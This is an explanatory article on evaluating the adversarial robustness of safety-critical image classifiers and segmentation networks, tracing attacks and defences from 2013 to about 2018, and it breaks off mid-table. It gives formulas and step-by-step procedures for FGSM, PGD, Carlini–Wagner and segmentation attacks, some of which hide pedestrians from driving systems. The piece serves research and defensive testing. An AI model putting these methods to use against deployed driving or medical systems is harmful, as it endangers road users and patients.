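# Adversarial robustness evaluation for safety-critical vision models

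## What a perturbation test measures

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. When the input is an image, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, an altered photograph of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign, but the model gives it another label. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its outputs correct under such changes. Researchers evaluate it mostly by computing perturbations themselves, running the model on the altered images and counting the errors.

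There are two reasons to run a perturbation test on a safety-critical model. A real attacker may turn up, and the test can find rare failures that random testing would probably miss, which matters even if nobody ever attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, since a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. An attacker searches for the failure directly. They also concede that few people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars, so the second reason probably matters more in driving.

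### From pixels to labels

A colour image is an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. An image classifier is a function f that takes this array x and returns one score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

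The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, and therefore the highest probability. Suppose a road-sign classifier is shown a stop sign and gives the logits 4, 2 and 1 to "stop", "speed limit" and "give way". The probabilities are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a perturbation moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probabilities become 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. The predicted label changes to "speed limit", and the rest of the car's software treats the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

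A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel of an image a class label, using a full set of logits for each pixel, so a 1,024 × 512 image requires 524,288 separate decisions. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, note that an attack on a segmentation network has to flip 100,000 or more decisions at once, compared with one for a classifier. All of these decisions depend on the same perturbed image, and a change that flips one pixel's label may not flip its neighbour's.

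Driving systems use classifiers to identify signs and segmentation networks to separate road from pavement, vehicles and people. Much of the published testing uses Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. In medicine, segmentation networks outline organs and lesions. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) uses polyp detection in endoscopy images as its safety-critical case, because a missed polyp can harm the patient and the surgeon needs the result during the procedure.

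### The threat model

No model withstands every possible change to its input. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign, and the model would be right to answer "speed limit." A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal and knowledge, and what the attacker may change and by how much. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivial to refute.

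An attack can be untargeted or targeted. For an image with true label y, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted adversarial example as one whose predicted label differs from y, and a targeted one as one that receives a specific wrong label y* chosen by the attacker. Evaluators sometimes find more errors by targeting each wrong class in turn than by running an untargeted attack, even though the untargeted problem should be easier, since any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

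A perturbation test normally limits the size of the perturbation δ, the array of differences between the altered image and the original. The usual measure of size is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. With ε = 8/255, every colour value may move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A limit on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, restricts the combined change instead, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

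The budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels square, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for the larger images of ImageNet. The budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters the correct label. Segmentation researchers adopted 8/255, and *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) still uses it. Budgets under different norms do not convert into one another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by only about 2.3/255, but the same budget concentrated on one value could change it by half its range.

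The remaining part is what the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For the image attacks here, the essential knowledge is the model's weights, which let the attacker compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the model's confidence scores, while others see only the final label. A third route is the transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and uses it against the real one. This often works, even between models with different architectures and training sets.

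Evaluators mostly assume a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, although hardly any real attacker would. The assumption comes from cryptography, where designers expect a system to stay secure after its workings become public. It also saves work, because a model that resists every white-box attack within a budget also resists every black-box attack within that budget, while the reverse does not hold.

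Real attackers do not keep to an ℓ∞ budget. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients. Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited". They defend it because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, although robustness to the small changes does not imply robustness to realistic ones. A bad result in such a test is therefore more informative than a good one. Results under different threat models also should not be ranked together, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that control machines, says of attack success rates in general.

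### Two forms of attack

Most attacks solve one of two optimisation problems. The first fixes the budget and looks for the greatest damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the road-sign example, the perturbation raises it from 0.17 to 1.05. The attacker needs a loss because it changes with each small step towards a different label, while the label itself stays the same until it flips. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to move each colour value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats such steps and brings the perturbation back within the allowed budget after each one.

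The second form fixes the damage and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ over all δ for which f(x + δ) contains the chosen error

The chosen error for a classifier is a wrong label, but for a segmentation network the evaluator has to decide how much error counts as a failure. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) gives the example of wrong labels on 99% of the pixels.

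Massena and colleagues connect the two forms to two questions a safety engineer might ask. The first is how badly the system can perform under a perturbation of a given size, and the second is how large a perturbation it takes to push performance below a given level. The first form gives accuracy at one budget, so the evaluator must run the attack again for every other budget. The second gives a distance for each image, and sorting the images by distance produces a curve of accuracy against budget.

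### Why the test is one-sided

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. It is hard to measure because there are too many perturbations to test individually. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so a single image has roughly 10^3780 perturbed versions. No efficient general method is known either, since exact computation for the usual norm-bounded sets is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, as Croce and colleagues note in the RobustBench paper.

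Evaluators run an attack and count the images on which it fails. One successful perturbation shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not show that it is. The attacker may have taken too few steps, used the wrong step size or followed an uninformative gradient. Robust accuracy measured with a given attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

If a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images without an attack, and an attack then fools it on 300 of those 900, the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 60%. This is only an upper bound, and the true value could be anything down to zero. Suppose a later attack fools the model on 200 of the 900. If all 200 are among the first 300, the bound stays at 60%. If 100 of them are new, it falls to 50%, even though the second attack fooled the model on fewer images than the first. This is why Carlini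 and colleagues ask evaluators to take the worst result for each image across all attacks before averaging.

Some errors in an attack can be detected from its results. A larger budget must never lower the attack's success rate, and an attack in many steps should beat one in a single step. Black-box attacks should not outperform white-box ones. When they do, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and a reported accuracy above that means the attack is broken. These checks catch many bad evaluations, but a result that passes them is still only an upper bound on the true value. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could still satisfy their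 whole checklist.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's output on a given input. The share of images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound is often far below the upper bound obtained from attacks.

### Attacks, noise and weather

Engineers also use "robustness" to mean a model's ability to cope with noise, blur, fog, snow or a poor camera. In the standard test for this, the evaluator applies a fixed list of corruptions at several strengths and averages the model's accuracy over all of them. This test samples typical cases, whereas an adversarial test looks for the worst case in a different set of changes.

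In a linear model, a worst-case perturbation can shift the score far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is the sum of d colour values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by dε. Random noise that moves every value by ε up or down mostly cancels, so the typical shift is about √d·ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attacker's shift is about 55 times larger. Neural networks are not linear, so this ratio does not apply to them, but the cancellation is much of the reason a model can ignore visible random noise and still fail under a perturbation too small to see.

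Good results in an adversarial test do not guarantee good results in a corruption test, or the reverse. Adversarially robust models tend to resist random noise better than ordinary models, but fog can change nearly every pixel by far more than 8/255, which is outside the range the adversarial test covers. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) accordingly reports segmentation models' results under attacks and under common corruptions separately. Most corruption tests use computer-generated fog and noise, and *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines whether these predict how segmentation models behave under real corruptions.

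### Counting errors in a segmented image

For a classifier an answer is right or wrong. A segmentation can be wrong in part, and the way of counting decides what an evaluator notices. Pixel accuracy is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of all pixels. Intersection over union (IoU) works class by class:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels of the class that the network labels correctly, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of pixels of the class that it misses. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

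If an image has 100 pixels, 90 of them road and 10 a pedestrian, and an attack makes the network label everything as road, pixel accuracy is still 90%. The road IoU is 90/(90 + 10 + 0) = 0.9, the pedestrian IoU is 0, and the mIoU is 0.45. A different attack that leaves the pedestrian correctly labeled but makes the network label 10 road pixels as pedestrian produces the same number of wrong pixels.

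| Outcome | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, perfect labels | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian erased | 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Ten road pixels labelled pedestrian | 90% | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Most segmentation papers report mIoU because, unlike pixel accuracy, it can distinguish a pedestrian the network missed from one it marked as too large. Pixel accuracy can also be misleading on real images. Halmosi and colleagues found that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set of PASCAL VOC 2012, a common benchmark with 20 object classes. A network that labelled every pixel as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74% and, with background counted as a 21st class, an mIoU of about 3.5%.

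The mIoU has weaknesses too. It weights all classes equally, so in a scheme with 20 classes each class contributes at most 0.05 to the total, and pedestrians count for no more than the sky. Its value also depends on whether the evaluator pools the pixel counts over all images before dividing (class-wise mIoU) or averages the values computed for each image (image-wise mIoU), because pooling lets large objects outweigh small ones. Where one kind of error matters most, a narrower measure may be better. For polyps, Massena and colleagues use the false negative rate, the share of true polyp pixels that the network misses. For the pedestrian in the 100-pixel image, this rate is 100%.

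## 2013 to 2017: the first attacks on image classifiers and the first broken defences

Until 2013, most researchers took it for granted that a network which labels an image correctly will also label nearly identical images correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this is false for deep image classifiers. For an image x and a wrong label t, they looked for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network answer t while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. Since an optimiser cannot follow a label that changes in jumps, they solved a smoother problem:

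minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(f(x + δ), t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

L is the cross-entropy loss for the wrong label t, so lowering it makes t more probable. The constant c controls how heavily large perturbations are penalised. If c is too high, the label never changes, and if it is too low, the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. The attack therefore searched over values of c, running L-BFGS for each one. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients.

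The search succeeded on every image tested. The networks included several small classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, then a leading classifier for ImageNet photographs. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled unrelated photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0–1 pixel scale, less than two of the 255 steps. Digits under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while computed perturbations roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

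The perturbations also transferred between networks trained on different images, though they had to be larger to cause many errors. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained one network on each. Perturbations that fooled the first network on every test image caused only 5.9% errors on the second, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused under 3%.

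They had no firm explanation, but suggested that adversarial images lie in rare "pockets" scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. They also bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input. The bounds for its eight main layers multiply to roughly 790,000, which would allow a tiny change in the input to become a large one in the output. A small enough bound would rule out harmful perturbations, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

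### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Many networks consist largely of linear operations, and a linear function of many inputs is easy to shift. The linear model described earlier had weights of +1 and −1. More generally, with n weights of mean absolute value m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight shifts the score by

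ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 inputs. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the score shifts by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7, although each input contributes only about 0.00003. If the score is the correct class's logit minus a rival's, a drop of 4.7 divides the odds of the correct class against the rival by about 110. That drop is larger than the lead of 2 that "stop" had over "speed limit" in the earlier road-sign example.

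For a network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss at the image. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The attacker runs the network once, computes how the loss changes with each colour value, keeps only the signs and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. FGSM needs one gradient computation per image instead of the many that L-BFGS needs. On a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression model that told threes from sevens, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a quarter of the brightness range, which they considered fair for MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

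The linear account also explains why adversarial images transfer between networks better than the idea that they lie in scattered pockets. If the direction of a perturbation is what matters, adversarial images fill broad regions, and networks that have learned similar weights from similar data will share many of these regions. In support of this, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled the same perturbed digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

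Later measurements only partly support the linear explanation. A network built from piecewise linear units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in the same region. It found that they do not, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction, and presented this as a refutation of the linear explanation's basic assumption. However, many slight bends can add up to a nearly straight line. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the target class's logit from an image to its adversarial version, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that its correlation with a straight line was above 0.9. The strict version of the linear explanation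 therefore fails, but both results fit a looser version, in which logits change roughly linearly over the short distances that matter.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early defence came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation was originally a way to compress a network by training a small one on the probabilities that a large one produces. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one smoother. It relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

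p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The road-sign logits 4, 2 and 1 give 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, but 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 at T = 10. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, records its probabilities for every training image, and trains a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 when deploying the second network.

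Papernot and colleagues argued that the probabilities hold information that a plain label lacks, for example that a particular 7 looks like a 1, and that this information discourages overconfident answers. They also showed mathematically that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input. In their tests, distillation cut the success rate of an attack that altered a few pixels at a time to reach a chosen wrong label from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM.

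The weak point in the derivation was its assumption that the logits are fixed. A network trained at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided and saturate it. If the road-sign logits become 400, 200 and 100, the probability of "speed limit" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks usually compute with, so the computer stores it as exactly 0, and the probability of "stop" becomes exactly 1.

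An attack that works through these probabilities then gets a gradient of zero. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1. L-BFGS stops at its starting point, and FGSM returns the original image because the sign of zero is zero. The adversarial images still exist, though. Multiplying all the logits by 100 never changes which one is largest, so the scaling by itself doesn't change any image's label. This was an early case of gradient masking, which researchers soon found in many other defences.

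The first attack to break defensive distillation appeared in the same month as the FGSM result. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reduced the logits, which are the inputs to the softmax, before computing gradients and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached its chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Dividing the logits by T also restored the L-BFGS attack but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

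### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Their longer paper, from August 2016, replaced these repairs with an attack that avoids the softmax altogether. For a target label t, the version for the ℓ2 norm solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} f(x′)_i − f(x′)_t , −κ )

The term ‖δ‖₂² keeps the perturbation small. The function g measures how far the attack is from succeeding, as the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. For the road sign with logits 4, 2 and 1 and the target "speed limit", g is 4 − 2 = 2. Once "speed limit" has the highest logit, the difference turns negative. With κ = 0, g then stays at 0, and the optimiser can reduce the objective only by shrinking the perturbation. With a larger κ, the optimiser continues until the target's logit leads by κ, which produces a more confident error.

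The constant c balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest value that still produced the target label, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. A change of variables, x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), keeps the colour values between 0 and 1 while the attack optimises over w, which can take any value. At the end, the attack rounds the colour values to multiples of 1/255. If the rounded image no longer produces the target label, the attack searches nearby images for one that does.

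Saturation cannot stop this attack. With distilled logits of 400, 200 and 100, g is 200, and its slopes with respect to the two largest logits are still +1 and −1. Carlini and Wagner also compared seven objectives on ordinary networks and found that cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, gave some of the worst results. The cross-entropy gradient was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial image, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

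On distilled networks, the ℓ2 attack reached the target label for 100% of the images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as did versions for the ℓ∞ norm and for the number of changed pixels. These success rates count perturbations of any size, so the size of the perturbation is a better measure of the defence. For randomly chosen targets, distillation raised the mean ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but a perturbation of 0.60 spread evenly over the image still changes each colour value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

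Two further experiments showed that a higher temperature had no real benefit. In the original evaluation, raising T from 1 to 100 had cut the attack's success on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner repeated the sweep with their own attack and found almost no correlation between temperature and the size of the perturbation needed. They also computed high-confidence adversarial digits on an undefended network and tested them on a distilled one. With κ = 40, nearly all transferred, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients.

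### Why single-step training failed

Another line of defence adds adversarial examples to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this, but L-BFGS was too slow for regular use. FGSM made it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, and recomputed the examples against the current weights throughout training. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. However, the test used the same single-step attack as the training.

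In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways. They attacked each version with FGSM and the multi-step PGD attack, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
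| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, but it misclassified every image under PGD. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and relies on that direction staying harmful all the way to the edge of the perturbation budget. Training can therefore defeat FGSM by curving the loss surface around each image, so that the first gradient points somewhere harmless while the loss remains high elsewhere within the budget. Label leaking also contributed to the 95.1% accuracy on FGSM-attacked images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a narrow, predictable set of perturbations, so the network can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it.

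A transfer test exposes the same weakness. Mądry and colleagues computed PGD examples on an ordinarily trained network, and these reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 56.5%, compared with 95.1% when FGSM had full access to its weights. The problem is milder for small budgets, because the loss is often close to linear over such short distances and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. Still, Mądry and colleagues warned against evaluating with FGSM alone. One earlier paper had done so and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey.

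### Projected gradient descent and min-max training

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and reads a new gradient each time. Other researchers had already used an iterated version of FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues added a random start and made the method the centre of both testing and training. For one image it runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point x⁰ at which every colour value lies within ε of the original.
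2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values within the valid colour range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the return to the allowed set:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)) )

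Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image and ε = 8, so it must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start is 105 and the gradient is positive twice, steps of 2 take the value to 107 and then to 109, which the projection lowers to 108. If the gradient changes sign as the other pixels change, later steps can lower the value again. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. An evaluator can also restart the attack from several random points and keep the worst result.

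Mądry and colleagues built their defence on a single formula:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem implies that this update also reduces the worst-case loss if the inner problem is solved exactly. The theorem's conditions do not hold exactly for real networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice. With seven PGD steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

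The formula would guarantee robustness if PGD always found the true maximum. To test how close it comes, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, and there were no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on loss gradients would find much worse perturbations, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. They also published their networks and invited others to attack them.

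On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. An ordinary network scored 6.4% against FGSM alone. Part of this success is specific to MNIST. Mądry and colleagues inspected the network's first layer and found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, which cut off pixel values below a threshold. This works for digits that are almost pure black and white, but photographs have no such threshold. Accuracy also fell sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3.

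The CIFAR-10 result was weaker but more informative about natural images. The wide network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% against PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made from an independently trained copy. Increasing PGD from 7 to 20 steps had already lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points, and the 45.8% is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Even so, its accuracy stayed well above zero under every attack in the study, unlike that of the FGSM-trained network. Researchers still use PGD and adversarial training, as the 2026 paper on erosion attacks does for segmentation. FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack remain reference attacks in comparisons such as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

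### The cost in clean accuracy

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with FGSM examples reduced a digit classifier's test error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network reached 0.78%. PGD training later lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3% in a wide network and from 92.7% to 79.4% in a narrower one. On MNIST the loss was under half a percentage point.

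Mądry and colleagues attributed much of the lost accuracy on unattacked images to limited network capacity. A simple boundary may separate the training images well, but a robust network also has to keep every perturbed version of each image on the correct side, which requires a more complicated boundary. Their smallest MNIST networks could not learn one. These networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after PGD training they gave the same answer for every digit. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this explanation, since the wide network lost 7.9 points and the narrower one lost 13.3. But widening the network tenfold did not remove the loss. The wide network's error rate on unattacked images still rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, and a driving or medical system would make those additional errors whether or not anyone attacked it.

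## 2017 to 2021: attacks reach segmentation networks

Engineers usually build a segmentation network on top of an image classifier. They keep most of the classifier's layers, called the backbone, and add new ones that produce a set of logits for every pixel. The network inherits the classifier's weakness to small perturbations, but the attacker now has a harder optimisation problem. The loss is an average over all N pixels:

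L(f(x + δ), y) = (1/N) Σ_i L_i(f(x + δ), y_i)

Each pixel's label depends on a wide area of the image, called its receptive field, and the receptive fields of nearby pixels largely overlap. The attacker therefore cannot choose the perturbation for a pedestrian independently of the one for the road next to him. A change that helps flip one pixel's label may make another's harder to flip.

Cross-entropy makes this conflict worse. Its slope with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The slope is −0.05 for a pixel that the network still labels correctly with p = 0.95, and −0.99 for a pixel that the attack has already flipped, with p = 0.01. The flipped pixel contributes about 20 times as much to the summed gradient, so most of the gradient can come from pixels that are already wrong. This conflict cannot arise in a classifier,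 which gives one label per image.

### Erasing people from a street scene

In March 2017, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* how to hide every person in a Cityscapes image while leaving the rest of the predicted map almost unchanged. They took the network's own prediction and gave each person pixel the label of the nearest non-person pixel, so that road or pavement filled the gaps. They then ran a targeted, iterated version of FGSM towards this altered map, changing each colour value by 1 on the 0–255 scale in each iteration.

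With a budget of about 10/255, the attack hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the others in only about a dozen steps. The attacked network, an early segmentation design called a fully convolutional network (FCN), had a mean IoU of 55.5% on unattacked images.

### Dense adversary generation

The same month, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, published an attack that tries to make every object pixel wrong. Their dense adversary generation (DAG) drops each pixel from the sum once its label is wrong. For a segmentation network it works as follows:

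1. Draw a random rule for the image that assigns a wrong class to each class, for example "train" to every dog pixel.
2. Find the pixels that the network still labels correctly, called the active set.
3. For each active pixel, compute the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, and add these gradients together.
4. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0–255 colour scale, and add it to the image.
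5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no active pixels remain or the attack has taken 200 steps.

Because DAG uses logits, it also avoids the softmax saturation that had caused attacks on distilled classifiers to fail. It does not limit the size of the perturbation in advance, but the perturbations stayed small, averaging less than one colour step per pixel.

On 736 PASCAL VOC images, DAG cut the mIoU of an FCN built on VGG, a widely used 16-layer classifier, from 65.5% to 4.1%. The attack took 54 steps on average, and fewer than 1% of images still had active pixels at the step limit. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, the mIoU returned to 65.5%, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern rather than its size.

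The attack excluded background pixels for simplicity, which probably explains most of the remaining 4.1% mIoU. A network with an IoU of 0.85 on background and 0 on all 20 object classes would have an mIoU of 0.85/21, or about 4.0%.

Transfer between architectures was much weaker. The perturbations computed on the VGG-based FCN lowered the score of another VGG-based network from 70.7% to 45.2%, but that of a network with a 101-layer ResNet backbone only from 76.1% to 74.0%. ResNets are classifiers with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it.

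### One pattern for every image

Both of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, instead looked for a single pattern Ξ that works on images the attacker has never seen. They averaged the gradient over m training images at every step:

Ξ ← clip_ε( Ξ − α·sign( (1/m) Σ_k ∇L(f(x_k + Ξ), t_k) ) )

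Here t_k is the map that the attacker wants for image k, and clip_ε keeps every value of the pattern within the budget. To reduce conflict between pixels, the attack ignores any pixel to which the network already assigns the target label with a probability above 0.75.

One version of the attack made the network predict the same fixed street scene for every input. Another hid pedestrians and tried to preserve everything else. Pedestrians cover so few pixels that an evenly weighted loss hid only 41% of their pixels, so Metzen and colleagues put nearly all the weight on them. This raised the share to 92%, while the share of other pixels preserved fell from 96% to 86%. On Cityscapes images that they had not used to compute the patterns, the success rates were:

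| Budget (of 255) | Pixels matching the fixed scene | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The pedestrian pattern also hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another set of street scenes. The fixed-scene pattern only partly worked on PSPNet, a different and more accurate network. It reduced PSPNet's IoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the resulting maps did not resemble the intended scene. Both patterns require the attacker to have exact control of the digital image, so Metzen and colleagues did not claim an attack on a real car.

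### Comparing architectures

These experiments covered only a few networks. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2018, compared eight architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. They used FGSM and an iterated FGSM, each in an untargeted version and a version targeting the least likely class, with budgets from 0.25/255 to 32/255. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, a selection of the networks had the following IoU, in per cent:

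| Network (backbone) | No attack | FGSM | Iterated, untargeted | Iterated, least likely class |
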